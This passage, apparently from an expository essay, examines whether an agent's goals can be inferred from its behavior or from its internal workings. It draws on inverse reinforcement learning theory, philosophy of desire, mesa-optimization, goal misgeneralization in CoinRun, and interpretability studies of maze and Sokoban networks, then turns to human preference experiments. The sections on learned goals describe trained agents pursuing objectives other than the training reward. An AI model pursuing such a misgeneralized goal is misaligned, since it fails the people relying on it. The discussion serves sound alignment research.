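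The critic answered the arguments for Conjecture 9 with an analogy to physics. Physicists explain events by laws and initial conditions. Someone could instead propose that the universe began as a void and that its only law is a list of everything that happens. This account is degenerate in the same way as the indifferent planner. The true laws and initial conditions may be very complicated, they are more informative than the list of events, and physicists haven't finished finding them. Yet few people conclude that Occam's razor is useless in physics.

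Armstrong replied that physicists want to predict what happens, so they could finish their work if they had unlimited data and computing power. An observer who could predict a person perfectly would still have to decide which of the person's actions were mistakes. He also tried to strengthen the conjecture. The intended pair lets us calculate both what a person does and how far each action falls short of their goals. If the shortfalls are complicated and hard to derive from the policy, a program that produces both must be longer than one that produces only the policy. The critic answered that this assumes the point in dispute, because if the shortest program for the policy already consists of the intended planner and reward function, calculating the shortfalls takes hardly any extra code.

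The critic is right that the conjecture remains unproved. Armstrong's best evidence is that nobody has found a simple way to derive a person's biases from their behavior. That evidence is weak, because nobody has ever had a person's complete policy to work from, and no general method exists for finding the shortest program. But the critic offered no evidence that the intended pair is the shortest, and also doubted that it is. The simplest account of a human brain will probably have many components, and people would have to argue about which represent goals and which represent limitations. Another participant thought it would be astonishing if behavior came from a single reward the brain tries to maximize.

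Even if the critic's hypothesis is true, it does little to rule out the perverse pair. An indifferent planner might take 100 extra bits, but a pair of minus signs might take only a few, and the number depends on the programming language. In a language with a basic command for finding the smallest number, the planner that seeks the least reward could be shorter.

Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that their results depend on the choice of language. Someone could design a language in which the single character "0" stands for the reasonable pair and every other pair takes millions of characters. They exclude such languages by requiring that a few basic operations, such as applying a planner to a reward or inserting a minus sign, take little code. Ordinary programming languages meet this requirement, so the dependence on language doesn't undermine the two propositions. It is a greater problem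 for Conjecture 9. A language with short commands for human motives and common biases could make the reasonable pair short. People may think in a similar language, which would explain why others' goals usually seem obvious to them. But behavior doesn't determine which motives and biases should get short commands, so the language's designer has to decide.

### Assumptions that behavior cannot supply

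Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs *normative assumptions* about which goals are plausible or what counts as roughly rational behavior. No amount of observation can establish these assumptions. People routinely judge one another to be irrational and often agree in those judgments, so they must already share some of them.

People's statements about themselves are evidence of their goals only if we assume that they report those goals honestly and with some insight. One reader of the 2019 exchange suggested that a person who says "if I was more rational, I would be exercising right now" gives us evidence about their planner as well as their policy. But speaking is also behavior, and the indifferent planner produces the same sentence. Assuming honest and insightful reports is a sensible normative choice, though people can also be wrong about what they want.

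Perfect optimality is the simplest normative assumption. Another, *noisy rationality* or Boltzmann rationality, allows for mistakes but assumes that the agent chooses better actions more often. The probability of each action follows the exponential rule that MEG uses for a single decision, with a positive β. The higher β is, the less often the agent errs. An action's value is the total reward the agent can expect if it takes that action and then acts optimally. The assumption rules out the perverse planner, which prefers worse actions, and lets the observer disregard an occasional mistake.

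Assuming that a robot is noisily rational works badly when its mistakes are systematic. Suppose a robot wants to reach square 5 but miscounts and always stops on square 4. If moving right from square 4 were better than staying, a noisily rational robot would stay less than half the time, so the probability of it staying 20 times in a row would be below (½)²⁰, or about one in a million. An observer who assumes noisy rationality will therefore conclude that the robot prefers square 4, and further runs will make the observer more confident in this wrong conclusion.

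To deal with such cases, Evans and colleagues specified possible biases in advance in two papers from 2015. According to Armstrong and Mindermann, they used Bayesian inference to estimate an agent's preferences together with biases such as shortsighted planning and *hyperbolic discounting*, a tendency to give extra weight to immediate rewards, which leads people to abandon their own plans. The observer can consider miscounting as an explanation of the robot's behavior only if it is on the list, no matter how much data is available. Even then, the observer has to decide that miscounting is more plausible than a fondness for square 4.

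Recent work still relies on normative assumptions, though it often presents them as technical conditions. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) assumes that an opponent has bounded rationality and sets aside the "trivial case" of a player whose behavior is independent of its reward, which is Armstrong and Mindermann's indifferent planner. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) proposes collecting behavior on tasks where the reward is already known and learning from these examples how to infer reward from behavior. If the miscounting robot stops one square short on every task with a known goal, the observer can learn to correct for the error. This improves on guessing the planner, but someone has to know the reward on the training tasks, and the observer has to assume that the agent makes the same kinds of mistakes on other tasks.

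### When the observer assumes the wrong planner

No simple planner describes people exactly, so it matters how much harm a slightly wrong assumption about the planner does. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) worked out which of these errors are harmless, given unlimited data. Under their weaker standard, an error is harmless if the inferred reward function has the same optimal policies as the true one. Their stricter standard requires the two functions to rank all policies in the same order.

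An observer who assumes perfect optimality has no room for error. Even if the assumption is correct, the inferred reward function may rank the other policies wrongly. Assuming noisy rationality is much safer by the weaker standard of finding the right optimal policies. The observer will meet that standard if the agent takes every action at least occasionally and the best actions most often, whatever the exact pattern of its errors. To rank all policies correctly, however, the observer can be wrong only about the value of β. The miscounting robot violates even the condition for the weaker standard, because its most frequent action on square 4 is not the best one.

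Skalse and Abate also examined *maximal causal entropy*, a planner that optimizes for random behavior as well as reward. It resembles a traveler who takes a slower direct train because the faster route depends on making a connection. Skalse and Abate placed its tolerance for error between those of the other two planners.

None of the three planners accounts for an observer who is wrong about the discount factor. Suppose square 3 is worth 0.6, square 5 is worth 1 and the other squares are worth 0. A robot with a discount factor of 0.5 starts on square 1 and stops on square 3, because staying there earns 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 points and going on to square 5 earns only 0.5 × 2 = 1. An observer who assumes a factor of 0.9 will conclude that square 3 is worth at least 0.9, and possibly that it is the best square. An observer who knows the correct factor still has to decide whether the robot's impatience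 is part of what it wants or a flaw in how it plans.

The observer must also know how actions affect the environment. If a robot's wheels slip and the observer doesn't know it, the observer will mistake the robot's adjustments for preferences.

The 2022 results required an exact match, so they left open whether a small error about the discount factor causes only a small error in the inferred reward. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), Skalse and Abate replaced the exact match with a distance between reward functions, which is zero when two functions rank all policies in the same order. They found that very mild errors in the assumed planner can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), they report this for small errors about the discount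 factor and about the effects of actions. They also found that the ambiguity is harmless if the observer uses the inferred reward in the original environment, but may lead to the wrong policy in an environment that works differently, even if the observer has the right planner. This matters because people who want to know a program's goal usually want to predict what it will do in such an environment.

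These results show what can happen, but better assumptions do help in practice. Skalse and Abate cite experiments by Chan and colleagues in which assuming the wrong planner led to large errors in the inferred reward, but the errors shrank as the assumed planner became more realistic. However, the observer may not notice a wrong assumption. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) notes that when the agent doesn't follow the assumed planner, the method still yields a well-defined reward function, though not necessarily the agent's own. The assumption may also fail because the agent changes. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that earlier attempts to model human errors assumed the person's policy was fixed, so a beginner's clumsy moves could be mistaken for preferences.

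### Looking at how the program chooses

So far the observer has used only the policy. Armstrong and Mindermann suggest in an appendix that knowing the algorithm behind it may settle some cases. Their example is a hand of poker in which Alice has a full house and only an opponent with the two remaining tens could beat her. Bob has been betting confidently. Alice calls, so the hand ends and the winner takes the money. She may want the money and believe, from the odds, that she has the better cards. Or she may have the opposite goal in this hand, to flatter Bob by letting him win, and believe, from his confidence, that he has the tens.

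Suppose Alice is playing poker against Bob, and she calls. If her algorithm estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls when that chance is above one half, she wants the money. If it estimates her chance from Bob's behavior and calls when that chance is below one half, she wants Bob to win. Both algorithms make the same call in this hand, but through different steps.

An observer could therefore apply Occam's razor to these steps and look for the simplest account of how the program produces its moves. Suppose a robot stores the number 5 as its target and searches for a route to that square. The indifferent planner, with a reward of 0, predicts the robot's moves but doesn't explain the search or the stored number. If somebody changes the number to 4, the robot drives to square 4, as we would expect if the number represents its goal. A second robot that runs "move right until square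 5" as a fixed list of instructions has no such parts, and the indifferent planner describes it well. This test can separate the two robots, while no test of behavior could, because they have the same policy.

Examining or changing a program's stored numbers doesn't rule out that it plans perversely, choosing what is worst by its own goals. Suppose a program stores −1 for square 5 and 0 for every other square, and chooses the route with the lowest total. If the numbers are costs, the program plans well and wants to reach square 5. If they are rewards, it plans perversely and wants to avoid square 5. Changing the numbers affects its moves in the same way under both interpretations, so the observer still has to assume that the program is built to succeed. This is a much weaker assumption than a complete list of its biases, and for most programs it is hard to doubt.

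Armstrong and Mindermann add that an observer can infer Alice's goal by reading her algorithm only if its variables mean what their names suggest. A variable called "probability of winning" might hold something else. Brains and trained neural networks don't label their variables, so an observer has to find out what each part represents before inferring a goal from the mechanism.

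## Finding goals in a program's internal workings

To find preferences inside a program, an observer needs a rule for which internal states count as preferences. On one strict view, a program has a preference only if some internal state represents an outcome and helps cause behavior that brings it about. This view comes from theories of human desire, where the main rival view is that a desire is only a disposition to act.

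### Desires as stored representations

The philosopher Jerry Fodor held that wanting something means standing in a certain relation to a mental representation of it. He pictured the representation as a sentence in the head, which is a belief if it is in the "belief box" and a desire if it is in the "desire box". The boxes stand for different ways the rest of the mind uses the sentence. *On Being Inexplicit* (Chandler, 2000) quotes Fodor's slogan, "No Intentional Causation without Explicit Representation", and Dennett's definition of "explicit". By that definition, information is explicit in a system if a physical structure in the right place carries it and the system has a mechanism for reading that structure.

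Program A stores no target if its code is just a list of five moves, one for each square. Program B stores the number of the charger's square, and its code reads the number and moves the robot toward that square.

However, B's number is more like a belief than a desire, because it changes whenever the sensor detects a new position. If B has a desire for the charger, that desire is the instruction to go to whatever square the number identifies, which B doesn't store as something its code could look up. So on Fodor's view, B seems to have a belief about the charger but no desire for it. A more flexible robot could store the word "charger" in one place and the positions of several objects in another. Replacing "charger" with "door" would send the robot to the door without changing the stored positions, so the word would function as a desire.

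The philosopher Fred Dretske described a similar gap in a rat that has learned to press a lever for food when a red light flashes. One state inside the rat indicates the light and another corresponds to wanting food, but no state represents the fact that pressing the lever brings food. Dretske called the rat's belief in that fact *tacit*, and he allowed it only because it connects states that the rat does represent.

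Dennett thought such cases were common. His best-known example is a programmer's remark that a chess program "thinks it should get its queen out early", although nothing in the program represented queens coming out early. Chandler describes one way this could happen. Suppose the program prefers to move low-ranking pieces and to make aggressive moves. Low-ranking pieces have few aggressive moves early in a game, so the queen tends to come out.

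Fodor would say that such descriptions explain nothing unless they pick out an internal representation. Chandler instead counts early queen moves as a tacit desire if the function of the program's design is to produce them. On this account, program A tacitly wants to get the robot to square 5 if its programmer wrote it to do that. But an identical program typed by accident would want nothing, so an observer would need to know A's history as well as its code to tell what A wants.

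### Desires as dispositions

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009), the most widely held theory of desire requires no such representation. In its simplest form, an organism desires an outcome if it is disposed to act so as to bring it about. On this version, A wants square 5 and C wants to shuttle, but a person who tends to stutter also wants to stutter.

A more careful version says that the organism is disposed to do whatever it *believes* is likely to bring about the outcome. Stuttering no longer counts, because the person wouldn't use some other means to stutter. A fails for the same reason. B does better, since it drives to the charger location given by its stored number, but driving is its only means of reaching the charger. If pressing a button would bring the charger to the robot, B would still drive. A robot with a general route planner and some knowledge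 of buttons would come much closer to meeting the definition.

Even this version is too broad. The philosopher Dennis Stampe pointed out that a nervous tennis player who believes that a certain serve will cause a double fault may become disposed to serve that way. Other philosophers therefore require that the state's biological function be to produce the action, which is not the function of the player's belief.

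A third approach, which Timothy Schroeder developed from Dretske's work, identifies desires with whatever drives learning from reward. A, B and C don't learn, so they would have no desires. But a creature that could neither move nor feel could have desires if it learned in the right way, which many people find hard to accept.

For programs, the careful dispositional theory and the representational theory usually give the same answer, because a machine that can pursue an outcome by many means almost has to represent the outcome somewhere. The exceptions are systems like Block's lookup table, which could have the dispositions without the representations.

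### The stamp collector

A well-known parable is meant to show that even if a goal has to be an internal state, it can still be about the outside world. Some philosophers find a robot that always chooses whichever option gets it the most stamps. They discover that it knows the world only through sensors and a model in its memory. Since it has no direct access to its real stamps, they wrongly conclude that it must be maximizing a stamp counter inside its head.

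The program affects both the counter and the stamps only through the actions it outputs, so it is a mistake to suppose that it has special access to its own memory. It is also a mistake to say only that "it chooses whatever raises the counter", because that doesn't explain how it chooses. The program uses sensor data to build a model, predicts how many stamps it would own after each available action, and outputs the action with the highest predicted number.

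An engineer could also build a robot that predicts the value of its counter and maximizes that. This robot behaves like the first as long as the counter is accurate, but an experimenter can tell them apart by offering a choice between one stamp and an increase of ten in the counter. The first robot takes the stamp because the increase would bring it no stamps, while the second takes the increase because a stamp would raise the counter by only one.

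In the parable, the robot takes the stamp, and takes it again when the experimenter offers to set the counter to its maximum instead. The philosophers save their theory by inventing another internal quantity, which measures how good each action is to pick at the moment of choice. Like Shah's function U, this quantity can fit anything the robot does.

The test works only if the robot can predict what the offer will do to its counter, because a counter-maximizer that didn't understand the offer would take the stamp too. The parable also assumes that the robot's model contains stamps, so it helps less with Wei Dai's robot, whose model contains only colored cells that don't exist in the real world.

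### Searching with an internal objective

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) gives a criterion for whether a trained network has an internal goal. The paper calls a system an *optimizer* if the system searches internally through possible outputs, plans or policies for those that score well on an objective it explicitly represents. To apply the criterion, an observer has to find the candidates the system considers, find the stored objective that scores them, and then check that the scores determine what the system does.

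A robot that stores a target square and searches for a route to it is an optimizer. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle very well, but it isn't an optimizer, because only its designer did any searching. A and B aren't optimizers either, since neither compares alternatives.

Training a network is a search through possible settings of its parameters. If the trained network also performs a search, Hubinger and colleagues call it a *mesa-optimizer*. They distinguish three objectives. The *base objective* is what training selects for, the *mesa-objective* is what the network uses in its own search, and the *behavioral objective* is what perfect inverse reinforcement learning would infer from the network's behavior. Every system has a behavioral objective, though for something like a bottle cap it may be trivial.

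The internal search criterion is demanding, and it may require the wrong property. Hubinger and colleagues are mainly worried about systems that push the world in a consistent direction, and they say it is unclear whether internal search is necessary or sufficient for that.

### Responding to changed consequences

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, proposed a criterion that needs experiments but no knowledge of the system's parts. Roughly, an agent is a system that would adapt its policy if its actions affected the world differently. A rock that happens to fit a pipe may be the best possible object for blocking it, but the rock wouldn't change if the pipe were wider.

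The main example is a mouse on the middle square of three. It chooses left or right, but the ground is icy, so it moves in the chosen direction with probability 0.75 and in the opposite direction otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1. If the mouse chooses right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70. If it chooses left, the probability is 0.30.

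The test has three steps:

1. Change how the world works, let the mouse learn about the change, and see whether its choice changes. If the cheese is now usually on the left, or the ice now usually reverses its moves, going left gives the better chance and the mouse should switch.
2. Separate ends from means by cutting the links that come after each variable. If the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets cheese, it stops responding to changes in the ice. Its position was therefore only a means. Nothing comes after getting the cheese, so that is an end.
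3. Check that the response depends on the mouse's influence. If its choice no longer affects its position, it should stop responding to where the cheese is.

The second step can distinguish an end from the means to it. Maximum entropy goal-directedness cannot, because it scores a means at least as high as the end it serves. Kenton and colleagues prove that their procedure correctly identifies every decision and every goal, but only under strong assumptions. The agent must choose optimally after each change and break ties consistently, and the experimenter must be able to set up any relation between the variables and make the agent aware of it.

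A thermostat fails the test because it would go on switching the heater as before if somebody rewired the heater to cool the room. The thermostat together with its design process passes, since the designers would have built it differently had they known about the rewiring. Kenton and colleagues treat most trained networks similarly. They count the training process as an agent, but generally not the network it produced once the network's parameters no longer change.

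Program B also fails by itself. It reacts when the charger moves, but by a fixed rule. If somebody swaps the motor's wires so that "right" moves the robot left, B will drive away from the charger until it hits a wall. A robot that detected the swap and corrected for it would pass.

The two criteria can give different results for the same program. A chess program that searches through moves with fixed code is an optimizer by Hubinger and colleagues' definition. But if the rules changed in a way nobody had programmed into it, it would keep playing as if the old rules still applied, so it would fail the test for adaptation.

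### Reward in training and the goal acquired

The reward used in training only determines which networks training keeps. Once training ends, a network's actions depend on what it has learned, so its goal may differ from what the reward was for. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a network that is rewarded for reaching doors in mazes where every door is red. A network that seeks red objects would do as well in these mazes as one that seeks doors. If the doors are later blue and other objects are red, the network that seeks red objects will competently go to those objects instead of the doors.

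*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports this kind of failure in the video game CoinRun. An agent received a reward of 10 for reaching a coin and nothing for anything else. During training the coin was always at the right end of the level. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the agent still avoided the obstacles and ran to the end, missing the coin. Agents trained with the coin sometimes placed at random made this mistake less often.

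*Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the result and found that an agent trained with coins spread over only the rightmost 20 percent of the level could collect coins anywhere in it. The reward was the same in both cases, so the difference in what the agents pursued came from the training levels.

These experiments measured behavior, so they don't show whether the first agent represented the end of the level as a target or had only learned to keep moving right, which is the difference between a route planner and program A.

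### Whether a rock runs every program

To find goals in a program's internal workings, we have to know which program a physical system is running. In 1988 the philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that an ordinary object such as a rock runs every program of a certain kind. If he was right, finding a search or a stored goal in a machine would mean nothing, because every rock would contain one too.

Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, sets out the argument. A finite automaton is a machine with a limited number of states and a rule for moving between them. A simple one might alternate between states A and B, much as program C alternates between squares 2 and 3. Radiation and other influences constantly change a rock, so it is never in exactly the same physical condition twice. If its conditions over seven minutes are labelled s₁ to s₇, we can define "A" as being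 in s₁, s₃, s₅ or s₇, and "B" as being in s₂, s₄ or s₆. The rock has then gone through the sequence ABABABA, as the automaton requires. The same method works for any other automaton without inputs.

Chalmers objects that running a program requires more than passing through the right sequence of states once. The rock would have to go from A to B however it came to be in A, but a slightly different gust of wind might have sent it into a condition not on the list. It would also need the right transitions for states that never came up in the seven minutes.

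These requirements are easy to meet. Chalmers shows that any object containing a reliable clock and a dial with enough settings runs every automaton that takes no inputs. The requirements are harder to meet for automata that take inputs, but still too easy. For example, suppose one program prints 0 whatever number it receives, and another tests whether the number is prime and then prints 0 regardless of the result. If the first program also has a dial and keeps a record of its inputs, it counts as running the second.

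To solve this, Chalmers requires a program's state to have several parts, each in a separate region of the machine, and the right transition to follow from every combination of their values. For program B, one region would hold the robot's position and another the charger's. Setting them to 4 and 2 must make the robot move left, setting them to 1 and 2 must make it move right, and so on for all 25 combinations. An object could still meet this requirement if every part recorded the whole previous state. But with three parts, such an object would triple in size at each step and be about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times larger after 100 steps. Chalmers thinks a better definition should exclude even these objects, but he leaves that problem open.

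Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, replies with a weaker version of Putnam's claim, that over a limited time every open physical system goes through the same states as a program does in a single run. This may matter for theories of consciousness, but it does little to undermine attributions of preference, which are meant to cover what a program would do in situations it hasn't met. It matters more for preferences that one machine can run several programs at once, because there could then be more than one program in which to look for a goal. Chalmers accepts that one machine can do this, and Shagrir, in *Computation, Implementation, Cognition*, examines whether other theories of implementation can avoid that result.

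Chalmers's answer also suggests that before claiming some part of a network stores a goal, researchers should change that part and check whether the network's behavior changes accordingly.

### A network that looks for cheese

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, made an early attempt of this kind. They studied a network with 3.5 million parameters that other researchers had trained to find cheese in mazes. During training, the cheese was always in the five-by-five area at the top right. When the cheese was elsewhere, the network sometimes went to it and sometimes headed for the corner.

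The team looked at about 5,000 mazes where the two routes fork. The network reached the cheese in 71.4 percent of them. A simple statistical model using three distances predicted its choice with 82.4 percent accuracy. The network was more likely to go to the cheese when it was close in a straight line, even after the researchers allowed for the number of steps needed to reach it. They concluded that the network pursued different goals in different circumstances.

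About halfway through the network, its activity forms 128 *channels*, each a 16-by-16 grid of numbers laid over the maze. In eleven of them, the high numbers tracked the position of the cheese. The researchers replaced the values in these eleven channels with values recorded in other mazes. This changed the network's most likely move at the fork in 40 percent of cases when the cheese had been in a different place in the other maze, and in 11 percent when it had been in the same place. These channels therefore affected behavior mostly, but not only, through the position of the cheese.

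Next, the team removed the cheese and raised a single number in one channel to mark a new location. The network often went there, but marking some locations had no effect, especially those far from the path to the top-right corner. The researchers measured the effect by the typical probability of each step along the direct route to the marked square. In mazes of 13 by 13 squares, this averaged 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all eleven. Moving real cheese worked better, so other parts of the network must also have tracked its location.

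In a further test, the researchers recorded the difference in the network's activity between a maze with cheese and the same maze without it. Subtracting this difference made the network much less likely to go to the cheese, but adding it had no effect. A similar vector for the top-right corner made the network more likely to go there when added, but not less likely when subtracted. These results only partly match what one would expect of a stored desire.

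Most of these edits are like overwriting the charger's position in program B, because they change where the network registers the cheese but not whether it seeks cheese. Mini and colleagues found that subtracting the cheese vector often had the same effect as hiding the cheese. They describe the channels as representing a goal, but the channels look more like beliefs about where the goal is than like desires.

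### Plans in Sokoban networks

Sokoban is a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull, so a careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable, and playing well takes foresight. Researchers trained a recurrent network to play Sokoban without giving it a model of the game. The network solved more puzzles when it had extra time before its first move, which suggested that it was planning.

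Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, would call this planning only if the network formed plans, evaluated them by predicting their consequences, and acted on them. They first trained *linear probes*, simple classifiers that predict a fact from a network's activity. One probe was trained to use the 32 numbers that each layer of the network holds for a square to predict in which direction, if any, the network would next push a box off that square. Another was trained to predict, from the same numbers, the direction from which the player would next step onto it. Both did far better than probes given only the board.

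Together, the predictions formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, and the network sometimes dropped a route that turned out to be blocked. The routes became more accurate while the researchers made the network wait for five steps.

To test whether the network acted on these plans, the team designed levels with a short and a long solution. They used 200 levels for the player's route and 200 for a box's route. In each level, they added the probes' vectors to the network's activity to mark the short route as one it would never take and the start of the long route as one it would take. An intervention succeeded only if the network then solved the level by the long route. For comparison, the team repeated the interventions with vectors from untrained probes, and those results varied widely.

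| Layer edited | Player's route: trained probe | Player's route: random probe | Box's route: trained probe | Box's route: random probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Changing the plan usually changed behavior as predicted, and much more reliably than the edits to the maze network had. But only the plan changed, and the network still put boxes on targets, though by a worse route.

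In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) read the plans of another network of the same type without probes. Of its 96 channels, 59 held parts of a path. For example, a high number in a "right" channel at some square meant that a box on that square would go right. Erasing what these channels carried over from the previous step cut the share of puzzles solved by 57.6 percent, while doing the same to the other 37 cut it by 10.5 percent. Erasing a random 37 of the path channels still cut it by 41.3 percent, so the larger number of path channels does not fully explain the difference.

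The team also tried to change the network's next move by editing its channels. Editing the channels for boxes worked 86.3 percent of the time, compared with 82.5 percent for probes. Editing the channels for the player worked 53.2 percent of the time, compared with 20.7 percent for probes. The player's channels matter only when the player isn't pushing a box, which lowered their success rate.

The researchers worked out how the network builds a plan by studying its weights. Some weights start short path segments next to boxes and targets, and others extend each segment one square at a time. Walls produce negative numbers, which spread back along a path and erase it. If two paths compete for the same box, the stronger one suppresses the other. The network had trained on boards of 10 by 10 squares, and the researchers used this knowledge to get it to solve one of 40 by 40. They multiplied the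 weights that extend paths by 1.4, which kept longer paths from fading.

Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that mesa-optimizers that act as agents exist. The evidence for an internal search is strong, since they traced it through the weights and changed its results. It is less clear that the network has the explicit objective that Hubinger and colleagues require. The numbers in the path channels work somewhat like scores, rising along routes that reach a target and falling along blocked ones, but they don't record a path's length, even though training deducted 0.1 points for each step. The network usually takes the shorter of two paths because that one connects box and target first. The researchers exploited this to make it take the longer one.

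## Whether human brains have a utility function

Brains are much harder to analyze than Sokoban networks, but researchers have far more evidence about the choices people make. They have asked people to choose between bets, name prices and divide budgets. If a single utility function produced all of a person's answers, the answers to different questions about the same options should be consistent, apart from occasional slips.

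### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

In *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions* (1971), Lichtenstein and Slovic offered people pairs of bets with nearly equal average payoffs. In one pair, the safe bet gave a 99 percent chance of winning $4 and a 1 percent chance of losing $1, for an average gain of $3.95. The long shot gave a 33 percent chance of winning $16 and a 67 percent chance of losing $2, for an average gain of $3.94.

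In the first experiment, 173 students chose which bet they would rather play in each of six pairs. After about an hour of other work, they imagined owning each bet and named the lowest price they would sell it for. Someone with a single utility function would ask more for the bet they prefer. Yet 127 of the students asked more for the long shot in every pair where they had chosen the safe bet. The opposite reversal was rare, and 144 students never made it.

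Random errors cannot explain these reversals. Suppose each student truly prefers the safe bet with probability p, and sometimes errs when choosing or when naming a price. To fit the results, p(1 − p) would have to be 0.295, but it cannot exceed 0.25. At the nearest possible value, p = ½, the two kinds of reversal would be equally common, but one kind made up 42.5 percent of all responses and the other 3.1 percent.

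Fourteen other students played for real money on a roulette wheel. The experimenter showed them each pair three times, reminded them of their earlier answers and urged them to reconsider. Eleven still reversed their preferences at least once in the expected direction. Lichtenstein and Slovic's *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling* later reported the same pattern among casino patrons in Las Vegas.

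Lichtenstein and Slovic's explanation is that people use different methods to price a bet and to choose between two bets. To name a price, they start from the amount they could win and adjust it downward, usually too little. To choose, they can compare the two bets feature by feature. An experiment with 49 pairs of bets supports this. When the long shot offered a much larger prize than the safe bet, more people put a higher price on it, but no more people chose it. The amounts people could lose affected their choices but not their prices.

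The reversals also make people vulnerable to a money pump. In an interview transcribed by Lichtenstein and Slovic, a student priced a long shot at 550 points and a safe bet at 400, but preferred to play the safe bet. The experimenter described selling him the long shot for 550, trading him the safe bet for it, and then buying the safe bet back for 401. The student would then own neither bet and have lost 149 points, and the experimenter could start again. The student saw the problem at once, but he didn't think the long shot was worth as little as 399 points or that he would be happier playing it.

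Of the eleven students interviewed, six changed an answer after a little persuasion, three did so only after hearing about the money pump, and two refused to change anything. Most of the students therefore felt some pressure toward coherence, as Grace's argument predicts. But the pressure doesn't determine whether a person should change the price or the choice.

### The Allais problem

The French economist Maurice Allais devised a problem in which people answer the same kind of question twice but make conflicting choices. The table shows a version Leonard Savage used, in which somebody draws one of 100 lottery tickets.

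| Gamble | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| 2 | Nothing | $2,500,000 | $500,000 |
| 3 | $500,000 | $500,000 | Nothing |
| 4 | Nothing | $2,500,000 | Nothing |

People first choose between Gambles 1 and 2, then between Gambles 3 and 4. Many prefer 1 to 2 and 4 to 3. Let the utility of winning nothing be 0. Tickets 12–100 add the same amount to Gambles 1 and 2, so the first preference implies

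0.11 × u($500,000) > 0.10 × u($2,500,000).

The second preference implies the reverse, so no utility function fits both. The two preferences violate independence because the last column affects people's choices even though it is the same for both gambles in each pair.

Savage made these choices himself, as Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) recount in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*. After laying out the tickets, he decided to ignore the last column and consider only whether he would give up a guaranteed $500,000 for a 10-in-11 chance of $2,500,000. He found that he wouldn't, switched from Gamble 4 to Gamble 3, and concluded that he had corrected an error.

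Someone who stands by the original choices could reply that winning nothing is worse after turning down a certain $500,000. Counting that as a separate outcome removes the conflict, but we would then have to decide whether the distinction is legitimate. This is the problem Broome raised with the example of Maurice and the mountains.

### Consistency in a Dutch sample

Researchers designed both of these problems to expose conflicts, so the problems don't show how consistent people are in general. Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2013), in *Who Is (More) Rational?*, instead drew budget lines at random for 1,182 adults in the Netherlands. In each of 25 rounds, a participant received one budget line and divided points between two accounts with different prices. The computer later picked one round and paid out one of that round's two accounts, each with probability ½.

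The Dutch participants averaged 0.881 on an efficiency index that equals 1 when choices fit a utility function perfectly. In an earlier laboratory experiment with 50 budget lines per person, students and staff at Berkeley averaged 0.954. Younger, richer and better educated people in the Dutch sample were more consistent on average. The largest gap, 5.1 percentage points, was between the young and the old.

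Among households with similar incomes, education and other characteristics, those that scored one standard deviation higher on the experiment's consistency index also had 15 to 19 percent more wealth on average. The index therefore seems to measure something lasting about how a person makes decisions, although the correlation doesn't establish that consistency made anyone richer.

However, a person can score 1 by following a foolish rule, such as putting every point in the first account whatever the prices. This maximizes the utility function U(x₁, x₂) = x₁. But the two accounts are equally likely to pay out, so whenever the first is more expensive, the person could get a larger payout at the same odds by choosing the second. To detect such behavior, Choi and colleagues added a mirror image of each person's choices, with the two accounts swapped, and recalculated the index, and the average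 fell to 0.733.

The experiment also used only one kind of question. A person could divide points with perfect consistency and still choose one bet over another while putting a higher price on the bet they rejected. A high index is therefore evidence of a utility function for that task, but not of one that governs a person's other decisions.

### A worm with 302 neurons

If a brain had to calculate utilities to pass a consistency test, we would expect very small nervous systems to fail. In *The nematode worm C. elegans chooses between bacterial foods*, Katzen, Chung and colleagues (2023) tested a worm that has 302 neurons, which biologists know a great deal about.

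Researchers held each worm by the middle in a small chip, leaving its head free to swing between two streams, each carrying a different species of bacteria. One species is the better food because worms grow faster on it. A worm eats by pumping its throat, and it can use each pump in only one stream, so it has to divide its pumps between the foods like a budget. Halving the density of a food doubles the number of pumps the worm needs to swallow the same amount.

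Worms ate more of a food when it was denser. They generally preferred the better food, but when it was dilute enough, they made most of their feeding pumps in the other one. Across seven combinations of densities, their average choices satisfied the generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP). A utility function that economists often use for human consumers fit the averages well.

The test was easy to pass, because random choices would have satisfied GARP on these seven budget lines 87 percent of the time. From the results, the researchers predicted that worms would have at least a 98 percent chance of passing a stricter test with eleven lines, which random choices pass only 6 percent of the time, but they did not run that experiment. Each worm also faced only one budget line, so the test compared averages from different worms. Becker's random consumers show that such averages can be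 consistent even when individuals are not.

Katzen and colleagues then gave a reason to expect this consistency. They proved that a chooser with two goods cannot violate GARP if the share of its budget it spends on a good never falls when that good becomes relatively cheaper. The buyer who failed GARP in the earlier example broke this condition by spending 8 out of 10 on the first good when it cost twice as much as the second, and only 2 out of 10 when it cost half as much. A worm that moves toward whichever food has become relatively denser always meets the condition.

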